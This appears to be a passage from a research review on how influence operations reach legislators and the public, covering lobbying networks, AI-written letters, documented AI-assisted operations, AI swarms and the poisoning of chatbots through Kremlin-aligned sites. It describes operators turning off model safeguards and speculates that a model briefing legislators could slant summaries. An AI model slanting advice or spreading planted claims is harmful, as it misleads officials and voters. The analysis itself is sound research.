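Constituents also have some influence. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes a randomised experiment in which legislators who received at least one call from a constituent asking them to support a bill were 11 to 12 per cent more likely to do so. An operator might reach a legislator by persuading voters to call. The petition experiments showed that a short conversation with an AI system can get people to sign a petition online, although that takes less effort than calling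 a legislator.

### Why interest groups would pay for connections

Battaglini and Patacchini (2018), in *Influencing Connected Legislators*, worked out how lobby groups should divide their money if legislators influence one another. In their model, two groups with equal budgets want opposite results on a bill, and each promises every legislator a payment for voting its way. Legislators care about the payments, about voting as their friends do, and about whether the bill passes. Each legislator also has a personal leaning that the groups can't observe. In a large legislature a single vote almost never decides the result, so a legislator's wish to see the bill pass or fail has little effect on their vote compared with the payments and their friends.

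Paying one legislator makes that person's friends slightly more likely to vote the same way, then the friends of those friends, and so on. A measure called Katz–Bonacich centrality adds up all these effects. Legislator *j*'s centrality is

*b<sub>j</sub>* = 1 + *φ* Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *g<sub>ij</sub>b<sub>i</sub>*,

where *g<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of attention that legislator *i* gives to *j*, and *φ* is the strength of influence between friends. The 1 stands for *j*'s own vote, and the sum credits *j* with part of the centrality of everyone who listens to *j*. Each group spends until another dollar would gain it the same expected support from any legislator. If each doubling of a payment is worth the same to a legislator, this means paying in proportion to centrality.

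Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tom from the opinion models are legislators who care only about payments and friends. Rosa listens equally to Sam and Tom, who listen only to her. If *φ* is 0.5, Rosa's centrality is 2.67 and Sam and Tom have 1.67 each, so each group offers Rosa 44 per cent of its budget and the other two 28 per cent each. These shares match Rosa's and Sam's effects on the average opinion in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, because both are calculated from influence along the same ties.

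Rosa is worth more to both groups than Sam is, but the groups promise her equal amounts, so their offers cancel out and change nobody's vote. The money affects votes only if one group has a larger budget. Higher spending on well-connected members is therefore evidence that lobbyists expect connections to matter, but it could appear even if lobbying had no effect on the result.

Battaglini and Patacchini tested the model on contributions from political action committees, which raise money for American candidates, over five Congresses. They counted two members as connected if they graduated from the same institution within eight years of each other. These ties formed long before the members entered Congress, so lobbying can't have caused them. More central members did receive more money, even after the researchers controlled for party, seniority, ideology and the institutions attended. Other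 common measures of centrality, such as the number of ties, predicted contributions less well.

The effect is small. A rise of one standard deviation in centrality went with about $16,000 more in contributions, roughly 2 per cent of what the average member received. Battaglini and Patacchini liken this to the gain from belonging to the majority party, but they estimate that gain at about $114,000. Pairs of members who shared an alma mater voted the same way only 1.2 percentage points more often than other pairs, whereas members of the same party did so 43 points more often. An operator would therefore learn much less about how members vote by knowing their college friends than by knowing their parties.

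### Aides as gatekeepers

Influence can also reach members of Congress through their staff. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) cites research by Montgomery and Nyhan showing that members who exchange more senior staff behave more alike than their other characteristics would predict. This may be because aides carry ideas from one office to the next, or because they tend to move between like-minded offices.

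Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed 101 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and similar aides from 91 congressional offices in 2016. They asked the aides about their constituents' views on five issues, including gun control and the minimum wage, and compared the answers with opinion data from the same states and districts. The aides misjudged opinion on all five issues and often thought their constituents were more conservative than they actually were. 80 per cent of the aides said constituents' opinion was very or extremely important in their recommendations. Errors were larger among aides whose own views differed from their constituents' and among those in closer contact with business and conservative groups.

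Two experiments within the survey suggest how outsiders might contribute to such errors. One measured a sensitive behaviour without asking anyone to admit to it. Some respondents saw a list of statements and reported only how many applied to them, while others saw the same list plus the sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people the extra statement describes. By this estimate, about 45 per cent of aides had changed their minds about legislation after a group donated to their member's campaign. With only 101 respondents, the estimate could easily be far from the true figure.

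In the other experiment, aides considered letters from businesses more representative of constituents' opinions than letters from ordinary constituents. That gives a deceptive operator a reason to pose as a local employer, as others have posed as journalists or think tanks. An operator with a credible false identity might not have to make the first approach. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that congressional offices also contact people and organisations to ask for their opinions.

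The survey had a response rate of just under 10 per cent, though the respondents resembled senior aides as a whole on most of the characteristics the researchers checked. It measured what aides believe about the public, not what members do. But an aide who is wrong about public opinion is open to influence by anyone with a convincing account of it. Butler and Nickerson's results suggest that legislators will act on such an account, at least when it is accurate.

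### Letters written by AI

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators' offices would answer emails written by a machine. They sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Undergraduates wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, wrote the rest. The topics were guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers reported in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that response rates to the human and machine emails differed by only 2 per cent overall and not at all on three of the six issues.

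GPT-3 is now an old model, so writing quality is no longer much of an obstacle. The more important limitation is that a reply shows only that a letter reached someone. In Camp and colleagues' study, several of the offices that lobbyists emailed replied with form letters that praised education but took no position on the funding.

Large volumes of machine-written mail could also change how offices treat real mail. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025), in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, set out to study such wider effects on political attitudes and behaviour. If aides stop trusting email from strangers, they may rely more on lobbyists and organisations they already know. Fake letter campaigns would then become less effective, but winning over these established intermediaries would become more valuable.

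### When the adviser is a chatbot

The office that receives the letters can also use AI. Schuman and Harris, in *Bots in Congress*, wrote soon after ChatGPT's release that legislators were already experimenting with such tools. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch on AI-assisted replies to constituents, and reports that more personal and responsive replies increased constituents' trust. That gives an office a reason to keep using a model for replies, and it might go on to ask the model for summaries of the mail or advice on a bill.

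A language model used in legislators' offices would be an intermediary, much like Zelizer's caucus staffer, who delivered a one-page analysis and talked it over, both of which a model can do. If many offices used the same model, it could brief a legislator and their officemate on the same day, the combination with the largest estimated effect in Zelizer's study. It could also slant a summary of constituents' letters, and aides who misjudge public opinion would struggle to notice. As in Tsirtsis and colleagues' study of edited posts, a small, consistent slant would not require choosing seeds.

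None of the legislative experiments tested a chatbot's briefing, so the size of such an effect is a guess. Legislators may trust software less or more than they trusted the staffer, who worked for a caucus they had set up themselves. An aide who checks a summary against the bill would catch a false claim but could easily miss an omission. The effect would also depend heavily on whether offices use one model or several, since two models with different slants would at least sometimes disagree.

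### From access to a changed decision

Even a successful intermediary changes few positions. By Zelizer's estimates, briefing ten legislators who each share a suite with one colleague would win 0.45 cosponsors directly and 0.35 among the officemates, or 0.8 in total. Briefing all 20 would win about 2.4, if the estimate of the combined effect is accurate. In that state's 99-member chamber, a gain of this size would matter only in a very close vote, and party leaders press members much harder on votes than on cosponsorship.

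Evidence of access can also mislead, because lobbyists spend much of their time with people who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that lobbyists mostly give allies information and labour to help them do more of what they already wanted to do. If so, frequent meetings would show which side a legislator was already on. However, *Persuasive lobbying and the value of connections* (Awad, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that the closest allies are not always the most valuable contacts, because their value depends on the preferences and procedural powers of everyone else involved in the decision.

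Butler and Miller (2022) note in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* that few studies connect lobbying with the final outcome of bills. Camp and colleagues give a general reason to doubt that any one kind of contact has a large effect. Lobbyists, donors, party leaders, journalists and voters all press legislators at once, and they can't all have large, consistent and independent effects on the same vote.

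The experiments don't rule out influence at an earlier stage. The lobbyists in Camp and colleagues' study made their case when the bills were largely finished. Camp and colleagues point out that lobbying may matter more when someone is drafting a bill, deciding whether a committee will consider it, or amending it. Fewer people are involved at those stages, and a clause that nobody contests may never face a separate vote.

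When one person makes a decision, an adviser does not need to win over a majority. If advice has a 4.5 per cent chance of changing a minister's mind, it has the same chance of changing the minister's decision. Other people can still block that decision. A new regulation, for example, may have to get past the department's lawyers, a public consultation and sometimes a court, and the people at each stage may never have heard from the adviser who suggested it.

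## Documented influence operations and how far they spread

Covert operators don't publish their results, so the public learns about influence operations mostly from the platforms, AI developers and journalists who catch them. These investigators can usually establish what the operators did and sometimes what they planned, and a platform can count how many people saw the material. Evidence that an operation changed opinions or decisions is much rarer.

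### Deceptive networks in the 2020 US election

The best measurements of reach come from Appel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*. Earlier researchers had mostly inferred who saw a post from signs such as who followed the account. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave this team its view counts for 49 networks it had removed. It removed 13 of them for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while hiding who controls them. The other 36 seemed to be after money and used political posts to attract clicks.

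Over nearly eight months around the election, the networks reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, about 15 per cent of those who used it, and 3 million on Instagram, about 2 per cent. Three networks accounted for more than 70 per cent of the people reached. Most of the others had far smaller audiences, and eight reached fewer than 1,000 people each on Facebook.

The three large networks had one thing in common. Most of their viewers saw the posts because somebody outside the network had reshared them.

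| Network | People reached directly (millions) | People reached through outsiders' reshares (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge, a US marketing firm | 1.3 | 13.0 | 13.4 |
| A group in Kosovo | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Another network that seemed to seek profit | 0.5 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

Some people saw posts both ways, so the totals are smaller than the sums. Rally Forge, working for the nonprofit Turning Point USA, ran fake profiles of Americans from many backgrounds. It also spent about $1.15 million on Facebook advertisements, so it did not rely entirely on reshares. The Kosovo group had only six fake user accounts and a comedy page it had taken over. These seven accounts posted memes and links to websites that copied Fox News articles, and they reached more than 10 million people.

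About 2.1 million people, or 5.7 per cent of those who saw the networks' content on Facebook, reshared some of it. Most of them probably did not know they were acting as intermediaries.

This is strong evidence that deceptive messages can spread through ordinary users, but not that anyone chose those users for their position in the network. Appel and colleagues could not tell whether the operators had sought out accounts with many followers. A theorem by Akbarpour and colleagues implies that a message people readily reshare will spread widely from almost any seed accounts, as long as there are a few extra. The comedy page is the clearest case of an operator starting from a hub, and the Kosovo group had the largest direct audience of the three.

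The measured role of outsiders also depends on Meta's judgement about which accounts belonged to each network, and Meta explained little about how it decided. If it missed some of a network's accounts, their reshares would count as reshares by the public. Missed accounts could hardly make up much of the 2.1 million, but a few with large followings could account for many of the views.

In an experiment during the same election, some volunteers had Facebook feeds with no reshared posts. They saw less content from deceptive networks than people with the normal feed did, but they also used Facebook less. Too few of them had seen such content for the researchers to tell whether the lack of reshared posts or the lower use explained the difference. Networks can also reach millions of people without resharing. On Instagram, where resharing works differently, one network reached 2.8 million people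 directly.

### From seeing a post to changing one's mind

In this study, a Facebook "view" means that a post was on someone's screen for more than a quarter of a second, so many of the 37 million people may have scrolled past without reading anything. People who saw the networks' unpaid Facebook posts saw 4.8 of them on average, and most saw fewer, because 1 per cent of Facebook's users accounted for 55 per cent of the views. By comparison, the AI conversations that moved opinions by about 9 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted nine minutes.

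Among study participants who saw any of the networks' content in the 41 days before the election, it made up only 0.3 per cent of the political content they viewed on Facebook. Even for participants at the 99th percentile, the share was 3 per cent. A few posts could still matter if they contained a striking claim that people had not seen elsewhere, but the share gives no reason to expect a large effect.

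Facebook users who saw the networks' posts already tended to be older and more conservative than other users, and to see more content from untrustworthy sources. Comparing the two groups' opinions would therefore make the networks look influential even if their posts had changed nobody's mind.

Appel and colleagues surveyed participants about their knowledge of the news and whether they thought the election was legitimate, and recorded how often they clicked on partisan news. Only two networks, from Kosovo and North Macedonia, had reached enough participants to study. People who had seen these networks' posts were worse at telling true information from false and clicked on more partisan news. Most of these differences disappeared once the researchers adjusted for characteristics that people had before they saw the posts.

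The posts may still have had an effect. The researchers warn that unmeasured differences between people could hide a real effect as easily as create a false one. Both networks seemed to be seeking clicks, so the results are weak evidence about Rally Forge, which had a political aim and the largest audience.

Research on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, run by the Internet Research Agency, supports the same conclusion. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users during the campaign and again after the vote. They found no detectable relationship between exposure to the operation's posts and changes in attitudes or voting. Appel and colleagues note that 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. The most exposed users were mostly strong Republicans, who had little room to move towards Donald Trump.

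The 2016 result is more reassuring about average effects on voters than about rare ones. One per cent of the sample is about 15 people, so the survey could easily have missed an effect on the few users who saw the most. The researchers also had to infer exposure from whom people followed, because they lacked Twitter's records of what each person viewed.

### Accounts run by AI agents

Operators can now hand much of this work to AI agents that run accounts with little supervision. In September 2026, *The New York Times* reported that agents had been used to run thousands of fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok. American intelligence agencies and security experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. According to *The Jerusalem Post*'s summary of the investigation, US officials called this one of the first times that agents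 built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating messages.

One of the firms was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its agents ran on an openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and posted material for and against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, before a national election. Maor Sellek, a co-founder, told the *Times* that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and given the agents control of them, but that only about 1,000 worked. The agents left comments on posts to increase engagement, and Sellek said they were not very successful.

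IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and says the work is defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Posting on both sides fits that explanation, but it would also fit an attempt to set people against each other, the adversary's aim in the model by Gaitonde and colleagues. Whatever the purpose, a test on live platforms would show machine-written political comments to real voters.

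The Jerusalem Post doesn't report how many people saw these accounts' posts, and gives no evidence that the posts changed opinions. Sellek's remark about their poor results is the only indication of their effect, and a company accused of meddling in an election has a reason to play down its success. If the remark is true, about 1,000 AI-run accounts achieved little, whereas the Kosovo group reached more than 10 million people with seven accounts. The Kosovo group started with a page that already had followers, and posted things they wanted to share.

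Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations at OpenAI, told KQED in 2024 that AI helps operators produce more content and better translations but does not solve their main problem, which is getting that content in front of people in a credible way. For example, OpenAI reported in 2025 that a Russian operation it calls "Stop News" used AI in complex ways to promote a supposed African news brand with images, articles and short videos, but that its core account on X had only 172 followers.

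### A false research centre

Some operators get around this problem by working through people and organisations that already have an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes two such cases. OpenAI named the first "Dark Clark" and said the operators appeared to be in Russia. They mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and some of their work seemed aimed at politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

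The operators appear to have used an invented person, "Mia Clark", to control a body called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It recruited local people, who apparently did the research in good faith, unaware that they were working for a Russian operation. Much of what the centre published seems to have been these recruits' original work.

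AI had a fairly small part in this. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, though they also used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk reports that some of these fakes appeared online, and that some of the false claims spread far enough that fact-checkers and officials responded.

Their most successful effort began with an email that, they claimed, told schools in Lima, Peru, to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera. The operators said they sent it in May 2026 while posing as the regional education authority, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Bandera led a movement for Ukrainian independence that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one school held such an event.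 According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Polish outlet then covered the event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who profess support for Bandera from entering the country.

Here a message passed from a false official to a school, then to journalists in two countries, and finally to a politician. This is the clearest of these cases of a deceptive message reaching someone in power through intermediaries, but it is much weaker evidence of persuasion. The far-right Polish politician probably needed no convincing about Bandera, and only suggested a ban. The operators may also have been lucky, since they were targeting Latin America and the response came from Poland.

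The operators' own reports aren't enough to establish what they planned or achieved. OpenAI found that they took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned against taking their claims of impact at face value. They had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since they were reporting to superiors. The reports are better evidence of what the operators thought those superiors wanted, which in the Peruvian case was coverage in real news outlets.

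### False journalists

The other operation, "Bogus Bylines", came from Iran. OpenAI could not identify who ran it but thought it looked like a commercial campaign for hire. The operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles in English, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026.

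Mina (2026) reports in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that one invented writer, Ervin B. Hoskins, had a column in a small Florida newspaper warning Americans about the consequences of the war. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented writers. Hoskins also appeared on the American site Daily Kos, but in a section where anyone can post without review. Unlike the articles in edited outlets, that placement doesn't show that the operators could convince editors.

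It is unclear how many people read the articles. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, Antoniuk notes, but only a minority of a page's followers will see any particular article, and fewer will read it. The operators also wrote batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Nobody has shown that either the articles or the comments changed readers' opinions of the war.

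AI seems to have mattered more to this operation than to the Russian one. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that ChatGPT gave the Iranians language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have struggled to produce a few years ago. Small outlets that depend on freelance writers may be especially vulnerable, because a fluent article is no longer much evidence that its author is who they claim to be.

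### Approaches to particular people

Other operators have tried to influence a chosen individual. A group of China-linked accounts, which OpenAI named the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign, asked ChatGPT to write messages encouraging a YouTuber, a former Chinese police officer living in the United States, to talk about failures of American policy. The operators posed as Chinese immigrants in America, including students, mothers and investors. OpenAI considered it a novel tactic to encourage an influencer through invented supporters.

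The tactic is a fairly shrewd form of network targeting. The operators wanted more criticism from someone who already criticised the United States, and the experiments on petitions suggest that it is easier to get supporters to act than to convert opponents. Messages from several apparent strangers could also provide the repeated encouragement that complex contagion requires. However, the request for drafts shows only what the operators intended, not whether the YouTuber replied or the former officer said anything different as a result.

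In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from a supposed reporter named Michael Chen, who wanted comments on a Tennessee AI bill. As Tyler Johnston recounts in Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Chen offered only a written interview, used a generic address and shared a loaded headline in advance. Searches found no Michael Chen connected with the publication. Johnston concluded that the site's reporters were bots, and alleged that a political group tied to OpenAI appeared to fund it.

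Whoever sent it, the email went to someone who works on legislation rather than to the general public. A fake reporter can collect quotes from such people and learn what they plan to argue, even if no one reads the resulting article. Calvin was suspicious enough to pass the email on, but someone less used to dealing with journalists might have answered it.

An operator can also claim well-known allies without contacting them. The International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based in Israel, listed at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute. Much of the academic work on its website seems to have been copied and credited to the wrong people. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* linked the institute to accounts in Russia that had used ChatGPT to promote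 it on social media. The experts' names may have made the institute look respectable, but the experts never shared its messages with the people who trusted them, and its audiences stayed relatively small.

### Rating how far an operation spread

Investigators at OpenAI compare operations using the six-level Breakout Scale. A level 1 operation stays on one platform and does not spread beyond its own accounts. An operation reaches level 4 when mainstream media pick it up, level 5 when a celebrity or politician amplifies it, and level 6 when it leads to a change in policy or a risk of violence.

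| Operation | Main route to an audience | Level |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs", China, 2026 | Likely fake accounts on X | 1 |
| Five operations that OpenAI reported in 2024 | Mostly social media accounts and websites | 2 or lower |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Social media accounts | 2 |
| International Burke Institute | Social media posts and a false expert body | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Editors of real outlets | 4 |
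| Dark Clark | Schools, unwitting researchers and news outlets | 5 |

OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years. It reports that operations that get into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts, which supports the idea that intermediaries matter. But if OpenAI judges reach by this scale, the pattern is partly true by definition, because an operation gets to level 4 by appearing in the media.

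The levels also measure how far a story travelled, not how many people saw it. A story that few people read can reach level 5 if one politician responds to it, while a network with millions of viewers on a single platform may rate much lower. The number of viewers is probably a better guide to influence on public opinion, but the scale may be more useful for judging influence on decision makers, since a single reader can be enough.

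Ratings have risen from 2 or lower in the 2024 cases, described in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, to 5 in 2026. AI doesn't explain the whole increase. Dark Clark reached level 5 through an email to schools that impersonated an official, which a person could have written in minutes. OpenAI said both of its October cases closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The cases also differ in country, aim and budget, and one exceptional operation isn't enough to show a trend. According to OpenAI's report on its "Tech and Tariffs" case, from the same year, most of the operation's posts got little or no visible engagement, and no widely followed real account repeated its false claim that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

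### What developers see

An AI developer can see requests that never lead to a public post, so its reports are unusually good evidence of what operators want. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included suspected state-sponsored groups, state propaganda institutions, spyware sellers and politically motivated individuals.

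*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the principles behind their influence campaigns and help plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used it to produce articles. Using Claude for such office work makes the staff of an existing propaganda system more productive, but it does not give the system new readers. DiResta notes that whether such campaigns influence public opinion is still an open question.

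Iran also tried to use Claude to spy on ethnic minorities and dissidents, according to Bezhan's *Anthropic Disrupts Iran's Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents*. This spying requires some of the same information as network targeting, such as who belongs to a community and whom its members listen to. Governments usually use surveillance to watch or silence people, but one that has already mapped a group of dissidents could, with little extra work, choose seeds among them to spread a message.

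Anthropic cautions that its cases are the most notable ones it found and not typical misuse, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common such operations are. It also says that nearly all the cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its more capable Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one case, which concerned illicit copying of a model's abilities. The influence operations in the report therefore show what people attempted with less capable models, and may understate what they could do with the best ones.

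### Operations that nobody has discovered

All of these operations were detected, and those that escaped detection may have been different. Appel and colleagues think their figure of 37 million is probably a minimum. Meta may have missed some networks and had not kept all the data on others. The figure also leaves out people who saw only the networks' comments on other people's posts, and Rally Forge often used such comments.

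The missing cases could bias conclusions in either direction. Large, noisy operations are easier for platforms to notice, so the typical undiscovered operation may well have reached fewer people than the typical discovered one. But operators who are good at avoiding detection may also be good at persuasion. Operations aimed at a few officials leave especially little evidence. A false expert who wins the trust of one ministerial adviser might never post in public, and the operation would have no rating on the Breakout Scale unless a policy changed and someone traced the change to it.

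The investigators also have their own interests. Meta supplied the data on the 2020 networks, and several of its employees co-wrote the study. Platforms would like the public to believe that deceptive content makes up a small share of what people see. AI developers would like to appear vigilant, and OpenAI was a target of the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign. These interests are not a reason to reject the investigators' figures, but outside researchers usually can't check them. Appel and colleagues say they could not independently verify whether Meta's data were complete.

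Developers also see only how people use their own services. OpenAI learned about Dark Clark because its operators wrote their internal reports with ChatGPT, which Linvill told NPR helped get them caught. IntelEye used a model that anyone can download, and people who run such a model on their own computers leave no record with its developer. If the Russian operators had run their model this way, the event at the Peruvian school might still look like a local controversy.

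## Risk assessments of what AI adds

Most publicly documented operations reached few people, and investigators have seldom found that they changed anyone's mind. Researchers disagree about how long this will remain true as AI systems take over more of the work.

### The five advances behind AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues make the fullest case for concern. They define an AI swarm as a group of accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, vary their tone and content while pursuing shared goals, need little oversight, and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same material on a fixed schedule, which made them easier to recognise.

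Five technical advances, in their view, make swarms possible. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Advance | What it could allow | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination without constant central command | One operator runs thousands of personas | AI agents have opened accounts and coordinated posts on real platforms |
| Mapping networks and infiltrating communities | Accounts take up useful positions and suit their messages to each community | A simulation and a colour-matching game |
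| Imitation of human behaviour | Accounts escape detectors that look for suspicious similarity | Readers have rated machine-written falsehoods as more human-like than falsehoods by people |
| Self-optimisation | Accounts run millions of small tests and spread the messages that work | Projection |
| Constant presence | Accounts settle in a community and slowly change its language and identity | Projection |

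The claim about mapping networks matters most for network targeting, but its support is thin because neither of the two studies cited had an AI system map a real network. Schroeder and colleagues write in the present tense that agents can use systems that map social networks at scale and win followers in vulnerable communities. They cite the Indiana simulation, in which the researchers set how many users followed fake accounts. The simulation estimates the harm infiltration would do if it happened, but does not test whether AI agents could achieve it. For the claim that such a process can work across a whole network without central control, they cite the colour game in which bots helped people reach a shared goal.

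Senator Mark Warner made a similar claim, telling Bloomberg that AI tools can help foreign actors "identify audiences to target" (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). The article adds that it was unclear whether anyone was yet using such tactics against the 2026 midterm elections. Choosing an audience is also easier than mapping a network. Language models infer people's age and occupation well, but did poorly in tests of inferring who knows whom.

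AI agents have now run campaigns on real platforms, so their coordination is no longer just a projection. In most cases, the operators had turned off the models' safeguards, according to *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026). The campaigns were crude, and little suggests that they met the rest of the definition, such as keeping up a convincing identity for months.

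Influence operations are adopting humanlike behavior unevenly. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* concludes that between 2024 and 2026, pro-Russia and pro-China accounts on X shifted from flooding the platform to behaving more like people. But Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) reports that the Russian operation Doppelgänger was still posting in bursts timed to the second in October 2026.

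Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that agents might work from the periphery of a network rather than its centre, because they say early mobilisation often begins there. This fits the simulations by Watts and Dodds, in which easily influenced people drove most large cascades. The suggestion also weakens the case for worrying about network maps, because a network has many people on its periphery and few hubs, and an operator can fill peripheral positions by creating many accounts.

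### Synthetic consensus

The central harm described in the swarm paper is synthetic consensus. Accounts make the same claim in many separate communities, matching each community's style, and like the posts that repeat it. People who see seemingly unconnected strangers agree across political lines may conclude that most others agree too, and Schroeder and colleagues argue that people follow their peers more than the evidence.

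Agreement is informative only when people reach it separately. Suppose 25 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they judge independently, the majority is right 85 per cent of the time. If they all copy one account, the majority is right as often as that account is, and the account's operator controls how accurate it is.

In complex contagion, people adopt an idea or behavior only after several of their contacts have. A swarm could also supply those contacts without winning over any hubs, though the experiments on groups of AI agents gave this idea only mixed support. Schroeder and colleagues call their pathways to harm conditional, and expect more harm where platforms reward coordinated posting and less if people move to smaller communities or rely on verified outlets.

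Risk assessments treat one tactic as already in use. A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" copies articles across hundreds of websites that hardly anyone visits, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. More recent evidence points to a faster route into chatbots' answers, through the web searches they run when someone asks a question. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of the 128 relevant answers from each. The study looked for subjects that mainstream outlets barely cover, where a search finds little else, so the figure can't be applied to ordinary questions.

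The problem extends beyond obscure subjects. In October 2026 a fake video linked to Russia accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A popular chatbot is an intermediary with more contacts than any human hub, and an operator can find it without mapping the network.

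### Scarce attention

Sceptics mostly accept that AI makes propaganda cheaper and better. DiResta grants that it can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, and doubts only that researchers have established an effect on opinion. *From Panic to Policy*, written before the 2024 American election, argues that attention has replaced information as the scarce resource, that people ignore most attempts to sway them, and that falsehoods mostly reach people already open to them. The US military spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its own propaganda in Afghanistan and elsewhere, with mixed results.

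The article also argues that if researchers still can't explain how media change people's minds, foreign adversaries probably can't either. This is less convincing, because an operator doesn't need a theory if it can try many messages and repeat the ones that work, as Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to do. The harder problem is knowing which messages worked. Likes and shares arrive within minutes, but detecting changes in belief takes a survey, so a swarm that improved itself would probably learn to get reactions.

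The argument that attention is hard to get holds up better. Over three days in October 2026, more than 1,000 Doppelgänger accounts produced an estimated 150,000 posts quoting the operation's own material. Alethea found that the original posts drew little authentic engagement. By the following day, X's suspensions had removed about three quarters of the quoting posts. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part and says getting someone's attention is difficult.

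Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured that difficulty in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos by human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. The researchers then tried to recruit people outside a survey with an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

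Using this and two other ways of recruiting people, Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. The comparison strongly favours the chatbot because they assumed that a chatbot works as well in the real world as in a survey, while an advertisement keeps only 1 per cent of its survey effect. That was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. The median guess, 14 per cent, would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter. To match that, a chatbot would have to be roughly seven to ten times as persuasive as the ones they tested.

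Cheap production still helps an operator who already has somebody's attention. The invented journalists in the "Bogus Bylines" operation needed fluent articles because editors would read them. Cheap production may also bring in more operators, though every new operator competes for the same readers. According to Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, researchers at Georgetown, OpenAI and Stanford predicted this increase in operators in January 2023.

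Some operators may also care less about persuasion than the sceptics assume. According to *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Russian operations now try to change what people talk about, and rarely what they believe. Jackson interviewed two Clemson University researchers whose team had tracked fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from social media to Google searches. Someone who searches for a rumour has given it attention, whether or not they believe it. Opinion surveys before and after a campaign would miss this effect, but drawing attention to a rumour is a much smaller achievement than changing a vote.

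### How much a weak record proves

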